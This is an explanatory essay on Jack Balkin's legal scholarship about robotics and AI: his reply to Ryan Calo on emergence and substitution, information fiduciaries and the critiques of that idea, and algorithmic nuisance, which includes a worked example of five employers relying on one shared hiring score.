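# Jack Balkin on robotics law, information fiduciaries and algorithmic nuisance

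## Balkin's account of robotics law

Jack M. Balkin is an American legal scholar who works on constitutional law, freedom of speech and the law of new technologies. He is Knight Professor of Constitutional Law and the First Amendment at Yale Law School, where in 1997 he started the Information Society Project, a centre that studies law and information technology. Since 2015 he has argued that the law of robots and artificial intelligence (AI) should bind deployers, meaning the people, companies and governments that put robots, algorithms or AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) to use. He wants deployers to owe some duties to their customers and others to the general public. In a 2024 essay with Ian Ayres, he added a way to judge the harm done by software without intentions.

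Balkin draws on several old legal concepts. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable because a careful driver would have watched the road. Strict liability applies regardless of care, so a tiger's owner is liable for the harm it does, however good the cage was. Mens rea is the state of mind, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness, that a law requires before someone is liable. An objective standard ignores the actor's state of mind and measures conduct against what a reasonable person would do. A fiduciary is someone who must act loyally for a person who depends on them, as a doctor must for a patient. A nuisance is an activity that interferes with other people's enjoyment of their land or with a right the whole public shares. The standard example is factory smoke, which is also an externality, meaning a harmful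 side effect that falls on people other than those who cause it.

### The reply to Calo

Balkin's *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) is a short reply to Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wanted lawyers to approach robots as they had learned to approach the internet, by identifying the "essential qualities" that set the technology apart and then working out how they affect existing law. He defined a robot as an artificial system that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. He identified three essential qualities of robots.

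Embodiment is the capacity to do physical harm. American courts had long protected software makers from liability for purely economic losses, and Calo remarks that nobody thinks of suing Microsoft when Word loses a manuscript. But a robot running equally faulty code can break someone's leg. Emergence is behaviour that a system's makers did not plan and could not readily predict. Engineers often want it: Gillette reportedly got a patentable toothbrush improvement by feeding design parameters into a program called the Creativity Machine. Social valence is people's tendency to respond to robots as if to living things. Calo cites a bomb-disposal soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to "rescue" a disabled robot.

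Balkin admired the article but rejected its method. His title echoes *The Path of the Law*, the 1897 lecture in which the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. urged lawyers to look at what law does in social life and to stop looking for the essence of legal concepts. Balkin applies this advice to machines. He writes that thirty years earlier, people might have said that making calls away from home was an essential feature of a cell phone. By 2015, people used cell phones mainly for other things, though the name remained.

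Balkin's other example, the internet, is a stronger objection to Calo, whose whole method rests on lessons from it. In 1991 an observer might have listed the internet's essential features as easy movement across borders, cheap transmission and anonymity. By 1999 it was clearer that states could control much of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had supposed. A lawyer who had built doctrine on the 1991 list would have relied on temporary features. Balkin says Calo's own list of the internet's qualities looks stable only because he drew it up after two decades of social and technical invention. Balkin wants lawyers to ask what features of social life a technology makes newly salient, and what follows for human freedom and for some people's power over others.

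Balkin's argument most weakens Calo's claim about embodiment. Several of Calo's own cases, such as high-speed trading programs that destabilise a market, involve no bodily injury. Physical injury also stands out to lawyers largely because courts and Congress had already limited liability for so many other digital harms, so its prominence reflects American law as much as the nature of robots. Balkin accepts nearly all of Calo's account of emergence, and agrees that the word is better than "autonomy", which raises questions about the status of machines. He insists only that emergence matters to lawyers because existing doctrine handles it badly. He keeps social valence as one part of a broader concept, the substitution effect.

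Balkin and Calo never disagreed as much as the word "essential" suggests. Calo had already written that the possibilities and experiences a technology opens up matter more to law than its precise architecture, and he later moved closer to Balkin's view. Daniel Gervais, reviewing Calo's 2025 book *Law and Technology* for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, quotes him as now seeing technology as "a contingent bundle of affordances, rather than a stable construct" (affordances are the uses a thing makes possible). Calo credits the change to science and technology studies. Yet according to Wu's *Book review* (2026), under the book's method authors still define a technology's essential attributes before considering how it affects people's lives. That order is practical because a legislature has to write down what a statute covers, and Balkin's idea of shifting salience is difficult to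 put into a definitions clause.

### Who answers for emergent behaviour

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made "code is law" a slogan of internet scholarship. He meant that hardware and software can constrain people much as a statute does, for example by preventing them from copying a film. Balkin reverses the slogan to "Code is lawless", because a system that learns may do things that no one expected and no one would have permitted. For him, the legal problem is who is responsible for what the system does.

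When a robot harms someone, the people who might be held responsible include the owner, the deployer, the retailer, the designers of the hardware and the operating system, and any number of programmers. Existing law can deal with anyone who programmed the robot to hurt somebody. Usually nobody did, and nobody knew that harm would follow, so no one is liable under a rule that requires mens rea. Calo gives the example of a Twitter account, set up by the comedian Stephen Colbert's television show, that automatically put the names of Fox News presenters into film reviews. One of the resulting posts implied that a presenter had taken communion drunk. Readers who understood the joke would see satire, but the same sentence from a person might well be defamatory, and a court would have to choose between blaming someone for words she did not specifically intend and leaving the victim without a remedy.

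Negligence looks more promising because it doesn't require intent. It does require foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have seen the risk. Balkin notes that anyone who introduces a new technology can foresee that it will injure somebody at some point, but how and when may be much less foreseeable, and each possible defendant sees a different part of the system. Strict liability, which he calls a traditional solution, would avoid this difficulty. But he warns that it may stifle invention in a young field and may be out of place in criminal law. In 2015 he does not choose between negligence and strict liability.

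Even after settling the standard of fault, a court would have to find out who caused the harm. Robots run on layers of hardware, communication protocols and software, each written and altered by different people. Outsiders add apps and modifications, and updates arrive without the end user's knowledge. Self-driving cars may pass information to one another, more open systems give hackers more points of entry, and some programs learn to alter their own code. Calo had attributed much of the unpredictability to the complexity of algorithms. Balkin adds the number of people involved, which matters in court because responsibility for a simple program can be just as hard to trace if forty people have modified it.

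An old doctrine of accident law illustrates the problem. When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the victim need not prove carelessness, because barrels do not fall out of windows when warehouse owners take care. But the victim must show that the owner had exclusive control of the barrel. Calo imagines a hospital where several robotic systems have helped to diagnose and treat an injured patient. A manufacturer and one or more programmers may each have some control, and possibly nobody has exclusive control. The patient then cannot rely on the doctrine, regardless of how carefully anyone behaved.

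Balkin expects people to exploit emergence by claiming credit and legal protection for the good their robots produce while disowning the harm. For example, a publisher could claim copyright in a novel its program wrote but, if the novel libels someone, argue that no one can predict what the program will write. The publisher would play down emergence in the first argument and stress it in the second. Balkin says the law should respond by allocating benefits and responsibilities rationally, but in 2015 he offers no rule for doing so.

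### The substitution effect

Balkin's other problem starts from a correction to Calo. Balkin argues that people let robots and AI agents stand in for humans or animals, but for the most part do not mistake them for living things. People allow the substitution only for some purposes and in some contexts, and reserve the right to withdraw that status when it suits them. Balkin calls robots "special-purpose human beings" and compares them to margarine and to substitute teachers, who take the class but probably get neither the pupils' full respect nor the regular teacher's pension.

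Some substitution is emotional and almost instinctive. When a companion robot in the home sends personal data to a corporation, its owner feels betrayed, though nobody thinks a camera and a microphone could betray them. Other substitution is deliberate. A government may send robots to war in place of soldiers because the likeness is only partial. Robots can fight, but they have no families and do not come home in body bags, so their destruction doesn't cause the grief that draws voters' attention and reduces public support for the war.

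Emotional substitution can also have legal consequences by shifting blame. Calo reports Stanford University research in which people who performed tasks through a robot shared more blame for failure and more praise for success with it when it looked more human. He expects the makers of surgical robots to take an interest. They might negotiate with hospitals to have staff describe the machine to patients without a name or gender, hoping that an injured patient will not treat the manufacturer as the main defendant.

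Lawmakers can also practise substitution. Balkin suggests that they might impute mens rea to a robot as a deliberate fiction, so that existing rules on accomplices, or on employers' liability for their employees, could apply to the robot's owner or designer. He treats such fictions as tools, some of them stopgaps until better reforms arrive.

### Laws for the humans

Balkin returned to the subject in a lecture at Ohio State University in October 2016, published the following year as *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov, whose science fiction gave every robot three built-in rules: it must not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, it must obey human orders, and it must protect its own existence, with earlier rules overriding later ones. Balkin addresses his own laws to the people and organisations that use robots rather than to the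 robots themselves.

His reason is what he calls the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of imagining a little person inside a program, with good or bad intentions. Suppose a hiring program rejects nearly every woman who applies. Someone who commits the fallacy asks whether the program is prejudiced. Balkin would ask who chose its data, who bought it and who acts on its scores. As he puts it in the published lecture, "the problem is not the robots; it is the humans." Calo had already made part of this point when he wrote that little is gained by pretending that contemporary robots have anything like intent. Avoiding the fallacy doesn't rule out the legal fictions of 2015, since a judge who imputes mens rea to a robot in order to hold its owner responsible knows that the robot has no intentions.

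Much of Balkin's argument would hold even if machines came to have something like intentions, because a company that releases a machine with goals of its own has still chosen to release it and still profits from it. In 2015 Balkin limited his focus on human responsibility to "this early point in history", so he did not claim to have settled the matter for good.

The humans in question are mostly organisations, and Balkin's name for their setting is the algorithmic society: a society organised around decisions made by algorithms, robots and AI agents. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, describes data about people as the fuel of such a society and warns that the people whose data feed the system seldom control it. He separates power that is distributed, because it operates in many places, from power that is democratic, because many people share in deciding how to use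 it. Through its App Store, Apple can control iPhones all over the world. That power is very widely distributed and not at all democratic. Governments and businesses can use this kind of reach to govern large populations who cannot see how the decisions come about, and Balkin wrote three laws for them:

1. Deployers are information fiduciaries toward their end users, clients and customers, and owe them special duties of good faith and fair dealing.
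2. Private businesses that are not information fiduciaries nevertheless have duties toward the general public.
3. The central public duty of deployers is not to commit algorithmic nuisance: they may not use their advantages in information, monitoring and computing power to push the costs of their activities onto the public.

The third law specifies the main duty under the second, so the laws in effect protect two groups, the people who deal with the deployer and everyone else. Duties of transparency, accountability and due process follow from all three laws. The laws also solve part of the 2015 problem of assigning liability. Because the deployer is responsible, an injured person can seek compensation without first tracing a fault through every layer of software, although how the deployer should then share the cost with designers and programmers remains open.

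Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, recalls that early legal debate centred on the substitution effect, asking what happens to accident law when a car replaces its driver, or to justice when an AI system replaces a judge. Balkin's version was broader and also covered the owner who feels betrayed by a household robot. Regulators took a different approach, risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm across a whole population in advance, often under an expert agency. Kaminski's examples were Singapore's governance framework, the European Union's AI Act (then still a draft) and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. She found them all fairly light-touch and heavily reliant on impact assessments, in which an organisation studies the likely effects of its own system.

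This partly supports both sides of the 2015 exchange. Calo had foreseen that robotics might push several areas of law toward the kind of risk management used in finance and environmental regulation. Balkin had expected the distinction between robots and other AI to lose its importance for law, and Kaminski reports that European legislators were preparing to adopt a definition that covers systems influencing "physical or virtual environments." Balkin's third law is also closer to the regulators' approach than his 2015 essay was. The regulators borrowed from environmental law because AI harms, like pollution, spread widely and are hard to trace to a cause, and Balkin had already used pollution as his model.

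Kaminski worries that risk regulation starts from the decision to use a technology and then tries to fix it, so regulators may never ask whether a given system should exist. Risk regulation also generally offers little recourse to people who are harmed. She argues that well-designed risk regulation should include some liability, and a private duty of the kind Balkin proposes is one way to provide it.

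## Information fiduciaries: what companies owe their users

The information fiduciaries in Balkin's first law owe duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty to the people whose data they collect and use. Balkin had the idea before he wrote about robots. In his 2014 blog post *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, he explains that he used it in class to show how the law could protect privacy without violating the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States.

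Others had suggested something similar before Balkin. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, credits the idea to the late Ian Kerr in a post for his company, TeachPrivacy. Kerr wrote in 2001 that some relationships between online service providers and their users had all the elements of a fiduciary relationship. In 2004 Solove argued that any company collecting personal data should be a fiduciary of the people the data describe, even people who had never done business with it. He admitted that this was radical, since those people had entrusted the company with nothing. Balkin started with a narrower group, the end users of online services, and tied the idea to free speech law.

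Balkin's plan for getting companies to accept the duties grew tougher over six years. In 2014 he thought legislatures or courts could impose them, but he expected trouble in deciding which services to cover, so he took up a suggestion from Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, that government might offer tax breaks or legal immunity to companies that volunteered. Balkin developed the theory in a 2015 lecture and a long article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Then, in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016), published in *The Atlantic*, Balkin and Zittrain proposed exempting companies that accepted fiduciary duties from a wide range of state and local privacy laws. A company that declined would be no worse off than before, according to the extract in Balkin's post *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (2016).

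American law gives online platforms broad immunity from liability for what their users post. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin calls this immunity a subsidy and argues that the government should grant it only to platforms that accept fiduciary duties, let other applications that accept the same duties connect to their services, and allow regulators to inspect their algorithms.

### From dependence to duty

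Balkin's argument starts from people's dependence on search engines, maps and social networks, which record far more than users knowingly hand over, including how fast they type and how long they stay on a page. The companies can study their users closely, but users cannot see what the companies do with the results. In his 2018 essay *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, Balkin says that people in this position have to trust the companies not to betray or manipulate them. The companies invite that trust because they earn more when people use their services more.

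Doctors and lawyers are in a similar position. A patient can't get treatment without revealing things that the doctor could use to harm her, and she usually can't check the doctor's work. The law therefore forbids doctors to use what they learn against their patients, and Balkin concludes that it may bind online companies for the same reason. Under his test, a company of any size can be an information fiduciary, depending on the kind of service it provides and the trust and dependence that service produces. Merely having a search box doesn't make a website one. Because the test isn't tied to a technology, others can extend it to new services, as *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) does for chatbot makers.

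Balkin doubts that people's agreement to exchange their data for free services means much. A fact that looks harmless can reveal a great deal when a company combines it with a thousand others, so nobody clicking "I agree" can work out what they are giving up. The company can also change its terms later. Fiduciary duties would apply whatever the privacy policy said, and Balkin sees this as the main difference between his model and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which relies heavily on consent. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also identifies the weakness of "notice and consent" as a key reason for applying fiduciary duties to digital services.

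### The map and the pancake restaurant

The duty of confidentiality bars a company from sharing end users' data with anyone who has not accepted the same duties. The duty of care requires it to keep the data secure and to check on its partners. Under the duty of loyalty, it may not benefit itself at its end users' expense and must try to avoid conflicts of interest that would tempt it to do so.

In Balkin and Zittrain's best-known example, which Techdirt's *Would You Be Tempted By This 'Grand Bargain' On Privacy?* quotes, a driver is going from an airport to a meeting. Balkin and Zittrain write that Google Maps should not recommend a drive past an IHOP (a pancake restaurant) as the "best route" to the meeting "simply because IHOP gave it $20."

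Suppose the detour takes ten extra minutes. The driver asked for the best route and had no practical way to check the answer. Google used her location and destination to make money from IHOP and gave her a slower route. That is disloyal, even if a sentence deep in the terms of service mentions "commercial partners." If Google also sold her travel history to a data broker that had accepted no duties, it would breach confidentiality. If it left the history on an unsecured server, it would breach its duty of care.

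Balkin would allow Google to show her an advertisement for pancakes beside the fastest route. He says that the duties should fit the business and what its customers can reasonably expect, and that Facebook, unlike a doctor, does not have to act for anyone's health. Collecting data and selling targeted advertisements do not by themselves breach the duties, although he concedes that they create a permanent conflict of interest. At a minimum, an online company must not act like a con artist, gaining people's trust and then betraying it for its own benefit.

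The case is harder when a company takes payment to send a driver past the IHOP on a route that takes exactly as long as the alternative. Balkin defines manipulation as influence that exploits someone's weaknesses or ignorance, benefits the manipulator and leaves the other person worse off. This driver is no worse off, so the paid route might not count as manipulation. A traditional trustee would probably still have to refuse the money, because the rule against self-dealing is meant to remove temptation before anyone is harmed.

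The duties also "run with the data", meaning that whoever receives the data must accept the same obligations. Balkin's example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. Aleksandr Kogan, a data scientist, offered a personality quiz through Facebook. About 300,000 people logged in to take it, and Facebook's rules let him also collect data on their friends, an estimated 87 million people in all. Kogan was working for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used the data to build psychological profiles and target advertisements. Balkin argues that Facebook broke all three duties. It vetted its partners poorly, let them have data without requiring them to protect it, and allowed them to manipulate its users for profit. It also did too little to recover the data after it found out what had happened. Under Balkin's model, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica would have owed the same duties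 as Facebook.

### Data as speech

Balkin designed the theory around a constitutional obstacle. If using data is speech, a company can challenge almost any privacy law as censorship. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. Drug companies wanted the records for marketing, and the Court treated the law as a restriction on speech. In Wetmachine's *Information Fiduciaries Good Framework Bad Solution*, Harold Feld, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, points to an earlier case, *US West v. FCC*. The court in that case found that a company had a First Amendment interest in using its customers' information for marketing.

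Balkin's answer depends on how the company got the information. A stranger may publish a secret that someone tells him, but a lawyer may not publish a client's secret, and the First Amendment generally gives the lawyer no defence. Even if the words are identical, the lawyer learned the secret in a relationship of trust, which the state may regulate. Balkin puts the data that people give to online companies in the same category. He rejects the objection that only the old professions count as fiduciaries, because some fiduciary relationships arose long after the First Amendment was adopted in 1791.

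Balkin expects a similar benefit under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Under *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police often need no warrant for information that a person has given to a business. Balkin would require one when the business is an information fiduciary, since people reasonably expect a fiduciary to keep their secrets. The Supreme Court required a warrant for phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), but it did not rely on his theory.

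### Khan and Pozen's objections

The best-known attack came from Lina Khan and David Pozen, both then at Columbia Law School. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they agree with Balkin that big online companies need stricter regulation but think he has chosen the wrong model. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote the fullest reply to their points about company law and business models.

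**Shareholders.** Facebook is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires directors to serve shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that what is good for end users will often be bad for shareholders, because a less addictive site with stronger privacy would earn less. Directors would then have to betray one group or the other.

Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, says the concern about divided loyalty confuses the company with the people who run it. Delaware law places fiduciary duties on directors, while Balkin would place his on the corporation, so no one would owe loyalty to both shareholders and users. Directors must also keep the company within the law, even when breaking it would be profitable, and a fiduciary statute would be another law to obey. Courts also rarely second-guess directors' decisions about profit. Tuch reports that *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*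 (Michigan, 1919) is believed to be the only case outside corporate takeovers in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximise shareholder value.

Tuch is right about this, and Balkin also maintains that the two sets of duties are consistent. But the reply covers only what fiduciary law requires. Pozen told Fitch in a 2020 interview that shareholders will keep winning unless a reform leaves directors no legal choice. A vague duty of loyalty would leave directors plenty of discretion.

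Khan and Pozen, summarizing their article for a symposium on it, note that Facebook's only paying customers are advertisers. As long as that is true, the company has little economic reason to put end users first, and Balkin has ruled out a ban on targeted advertising.

Tuch replies that the law often imposes fiduciary duties on people because they are tempted to put their own interests first. BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020, has strong incentives to favour itself, yet the law makes it a fiduciary. If a duty of loyalty forces Facebook to give up some income, critics of its business model should welcome that. Balkin now says the duties will transform existing business models.

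This reply only half succeeds. It shows that the law can impose duties on companies with bad incentives, but Balkin's minimum, a ban on acting like a con artist, might change little. And unlike Facebook's users, BlackRock's customers pay the company, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. Tuch himself accepts that the model needs a clearer account of how strict the duties would be.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, propose a stricter duty than Balkin's. In the passage that Solove quotes, they would forbid companies to design digital tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them, but only to the extent that those people have exposed themselves. The paid route past the IHOP may well fail that test even if it adds no time to the drive, and a feed built to keep people scrolling probably would.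 The stricter duty is a better answer to Khan and Pozen than Balkin's minimum, but companies would fight it much harder.

Khan and Pozen dispute the comparison between Facebook and a doctor. A doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms to treat her, but Facebook does not need to track people across the internet to pass messages between them. They call the data "the price Facebook has chosen to set." Facebook also does not offer anything like a doctor's individual judgement. They add that patients understand the basic terms of treatment, but surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that it collects data to classify their interests and traits.

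Balkin never claimed the analogy was complete, and in 2014 he was already calling for different duties for different services. Solove complains that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally". He, at least, wanted to adapt fiduciary concepts to privacy law, not apply the existing rules unchanged. Tuch thinks financial conglomerates make a better comparison than doctors.

These replies are good enough to justify duties to protect the data. If Facebook collects secrets it doesn't need, that is a reason to limit the collection, not to let Facebook use the secrets as it likes. The survey result is a bigger problem for Balkin. It supports his view that consent is a poor safeguard, but it also weakens his claim that end users have trusted the company with their data, because many don't know the company has it.

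**Free speech.** Khan and Pozen doubt that the word "fiduciary" would help a privacy law survive a First Amendment challenge. Pozen's main evidence is *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. He adds that the cases most helpful to Balkin stress a close personal relationship, which Facebook does not have with its billions of users.

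The case weakens Balkin's argument less than Pozen suggests. It concerned notices that California required pregnancy clinics to give, and it did not allow doctors to publish their patients' files. There is therefore still a reasonable defence of a rule against leaking or selling data. A rule about what a company may recommend to its end users is much closer to regulating speech, and the comparison with a lawyer's duty to keep clients' secrets supports it less.

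Balkin's 2020 proposal offers another route by making immunity conditional on companies accepting fiduciary duties. But American courts also limit the government's power to make people give up speech rights in return for benefits, so a company could challenge these conditions on much the same grounds. Khan and Pozen have the stronger argument here, at least on duties beyond confidentiality.

**Distraction.** Their last worry is that a mild fiduciary law would use up the political energy needed to break up companies or ban certain sources of revenue. They trace many of the harms to Facebook's business model and market dominance. Pozen called the 2016 bargain "a raw deal for the public" because it would displace state laws such as California's, and he thought Mark Zuckerberg's interest in the idea should make reformers suspicious. He prefers to compare data collection with pollution, as Balkin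 also does when discussing people who aren't a company's customers.

Balkin replies that reformers need both kinds of law. Antitrust enforcement might replace one Facebook with twelve, all of them harvesting data, and competition for attention could even make privacy worse. He is plainly right about policy design, and Pozen concedes that the reforms could in theory be combined. The political prediction is harder to test. The Federal Trade Commission sued to break up Facebook in December 2020, after fiduciary bills had been circulating for two years, and Khan herself chaired the commission from 2021. The bills did not prevent the lawsuit, but none of them had passed, so nobody has seen how a fiduciary law would affect support for stronger measures.

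### Where the model fits

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks how well the fiduciary model fits depends on what the platform is doing. In *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, his contribution to the same symposium, he finds it a good fit for collecting and storing data. Doctors and lawyers have long had to keep secrets, and trustees have long had to look after other people's property, and these duties need little change to cover a database.

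Recommendations are harder. Most doctors have no financial stake in the medicines they prescribe, so a rule against self-dealing rarely restricts what they prescribe. Platforms have a stake in almost everything they recommend. Spotify has different deals with different music companies, and each post in a Facebook feed affects how long someone keeps scrolling. A duty of loyalty can't ban all these conflicts without banning most recommendations, but it would be meaningless if it allowed them all.

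Grimmelmann once proposed a test of honesty for search engines, under which the company does wrong when it returns results other than those it believes its users will find most relevant. The test works well for the IHOP case, because Google would be calling a route the best while believing another was better. But a court would have to find out what a large organisation believed, and Grimmelmann concedes that clear rules might work better. He doesn't think fiduciary law can determine what those rules should be.

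He thinks the model is useless for content moderation. A fiduciary is supposed to take one side, but YouTube can't, because its video makers want their work left up and some viewers want protection from it. eBay has the same problem with buyers and sellers. The model also doesn't help with a market in which everyone uses one platform because everyone else does.

Balkin can accept most of this. He had already written that his approach mostly leaves social media companies free to decide what to publish and promote, and that competition law should deal with their dominance. He and Grimmelmann disagree mainly about recommendations. Balkin wants a duty of loyalty to prevent manipulation, but Grimmelmann doubts that courts could tell a disloyal recommendation from an ordinary one.

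### The Data Care Act and India's data fiduciaries

In *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* (LPE Project, 2019), Feld wrote that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary under the common law, which judges develop case by case. He thought the idea would be more useful as a model for legislation.

In December 2018 Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and more than a dozen other Democrats introduced the Data Care Act, which would give online service providers duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. Providers would have to secure sensitive data and bind anyone who received end users' data to the same duties. The bill's duty of loyalty is narrower than Balkin's. It would forbid a use of data that benefits the provider to the end user's detriment, but only if the use would also cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive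 to a reasonable end user. The bill might well not cover Balkin and Zittrain's example of a driver sent along a secretly sponsored route. Losing ten minutes on the way to a meeting is probably not material harm, so the driver would have to persuade a regulator that the route was highly offensive.

The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Schatz introduced new versions in 2019, 2021 and 2023, but these also lapsed, and no version has been enacted as of 2026. The New York Privacy Act of 2019, which Tuch also counts as a fiduciary-model bill, failed.

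India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 calls any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data a "data fiduciary". The Act requires these organisations to keep the data secure and report breaches, but it imposes no general duty of loyalty and relies mainly on consent, which Balkin considers inadequate. The government published rules in November 2025 that gave companies until May 2027 to comply with most of their obligations.

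## Algorithmic nuisance: what deployers owe everyone else

Suppose a woman applies for a mortgage, and the lender buys her score from another company and turns her down because it is low. She has never been a customer of either business, and she may not know that the scoring company exists. Balkin calls an application for a job or a loan "a transaction between relative strangers." Fiduciary duties don't protect her, because they depend on a relationship of trust between a company and its end users.

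Balkin's second and third laws are meant to protect the public by forbidding algorithmic nuisance, in which a deployer leaves others to bear the harm caused by its automated decisions. That harm includes lost opportunities, such as jobs and credit, and greater exposure to surveillance, discrimination, manipulation and exclusion.

The same company can owe both kinds of duty. Balkin would make Amazon a fiduciary of the people who talk to its voice assistant, Alexa, at home. But smart devices also build profiles of their users and send them to other businesses, which use the profiles to decide what to offer those users. Balkin treats the effects of those decisions as a problem of nuisance.

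### Why pollution is the model

Nuisance law looks at the effects on other people, so a factory's neighbours don't have to show that its owner meant to harm them. To prove intentional discrimination, which might seem the more obvious model, a plaintiff has to show that someone meant to treat her worse because of her race, sex or some other protected trait. But a program has no intentions, as Balkin's warning about the homunculus fallacy makes clear, and the managers who bought it may only have wanted a cheap way to get through ten thousand applications.

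Negligence doesn't require intent either, and Balkin would still use it against deployers whose algorithms rely on skewed data or bad design. He is more interested in deployers who have been careful. In one of his examples, a business with a fixed number of positions uses a model that turns away many suitable people but rarely accepts an unsuitable one. The model is reasonable for the business, which will fill its positions anyway, but its mistakes harm the suitable people it turns away.

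Balkin thinks that automated judgement, like pollution, often causes harm because there is too much of an otherwise acceptable activity. Algorithms lower the cost of judging people, so businesses judge more people, more often, and on matters that were once too expensive to check. Mistakes then increase even if nobody becomes less careful. Businesses also reuse one another's judgements, for example by using credit scores to predict quite different behaviour. Balkin compares each company's contribution to a small amount of pollution in a river that everyone else uses.

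Together these judgements give people what Balkin calls digital reputations, and he sees several dangers in them. Discrimination can spread from one part of a person's life to others, and businesses get new ways to manipulate people. People may also reshape their lives to suit the algorithm, which Jotwell's review of the essay describes as a threat to their autonomy. Someone who believes that a gap between jobs will lower her score might stay with an abusive employer. That harm would be very hard to detect, because she never applies for anything, so no one refuses her. Balkin adds that people usually cannot monitor or respond to these judgements.

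A company might object that a score is information and that the First Amendment protects information as speech. Balkin replies that the law would regulate the discrimination and manipulation that result from the decisions, much as antitrust and consumer protection law already regulate business conduct that involves words. His reply is convincing for a rule about refusing people jobs, but less so for a rule against compiling or selling the scores, since Vermont lost *Sorrell* when it tried to restrict the sale and use of pharmacy records.

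### Five employers and one score

Suppose five employers are hiring, and each wrongly rejects a good applicant with probability 0.3 (the example is not Balkin's). If they judge independently, the probability that all five reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five rely on the same score, one mistake means that they all reject her, so the probability is 30%. Out of 10,000 good applicants, about 24 get no offer in the first case and 3,000 get none in the second.

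Each employer still wrongly rejects 3,000 of the 10,000 good applicants, so none has become less accurate. Good applicants also still receive an average of 3.5 offers. But under the shared score, 7,000 of them receive five offers each, though they can presumably accept only one, and the other 3,000 receive none.

Suppose one of those 3,000 applicants sues the first employer for negligence. The employer can reply that the score is cheaper than the method it replaced and just as accurate, and its records will support this. It had no duty to make sure she found work elsewhere, and it may not have known what software the other four employers were using. Each of them can give the same answer. American courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely economic losses, such as a lost job offer. She could lose all five cases, even though the employers' combined choices raised her risk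 of getting no offer more than a hundredfold.

The risk grows unevenly as employers adopt the score one after another, while the rest go on judging independently:

| Employers using the shared score | Chance that all five reject a good applicant |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.81% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 5 | 30% |

The first employer to adopt the score adds nothing to the risk, but the fifth adds 21 percentage points, about 70% of the total increase, by doing the same thing.

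Checking the score's accuracy would not solve this. If the supplier improved the score so that it wrongly rejected only 20% of good applicants, and all five employers used it, 20% would still get no offer. If the score's error rate stayed at 30% but one employer went back to its own method, which also had a 30% error rate, only 9% would get no offer. A regulator who audited each employer separately would probably recommend the more accurate score.

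### Measuring the harm and charging for it

The illustration assumes that someone knows the error rates. In practice, the applicant sees five refusals and each employer sees only its own decisions. The supplier may see the whole pattern but has little reason to publish it, so a regulator would need the power to demand its records. Even those records would not show which rejected applicants would have done the job well, because nobody hired them. To find out, some employers would have to hire a few applicants with low scores and see how they did.

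The baseline is just as hard to choose. Human recruiters don't judge independently either, since many distrust the same gaps in a CV and favour the same universities. If their shared prejudices already left 10% of good applicants without an offer, the score would add 20 percentage points, not nearly 30. Balkin targets "socially unjustified" costs, but a court can't tell from that phrase how much exclusion is too much.

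Keith Hylton, a legal economist whom Balkin cites, offers a test that would identify extreme cases but leave plenty of room for argument about the rest. In his account, nuisance liability makes sense when an activity harms outsiders far more than it benefits them, or when the harm far exceeds its background level. For hiring, the background would be the exclusion that ordinary recruitment already causes. A deployer could also claim a benefit to outsiders if cheap screening let it consider applications that no one would otherwise have read.

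Dividing damages among deployers is harder still. If each employer pays for the risk it added, the last to adopt the score pays most and the first pays nothing. Equal shares would be simpler. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed women harmed by the drug DES to recover from its makers according to market share, because the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. But each of those pills was dangerous by itself, whereas the first employer's use of the score leaves good applicants without any offer only because others follow. It seems unfair to make that employer pay for their later choices. A fee on automated decisions, set in advance, would avoid the problem because nobody would have to prove which employer harmed which applicant.

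Existing nuisance doctrine is another reason to rely on regulators. Private nuisance protects interests in land, and a job applicant has no land at stake. Public nuisance is wider, but a private person can generally sue only if her harm differs in kind from the harm to everyone else. Otherwise public officials have to bring the case, or a legislature or agency has to make rules. Balkin leaves that choice to the state. Courts may resist extending public nuisance to algorithms. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance did not cover making and selling a lawful product. A supplier of hiring software would cite that decision.

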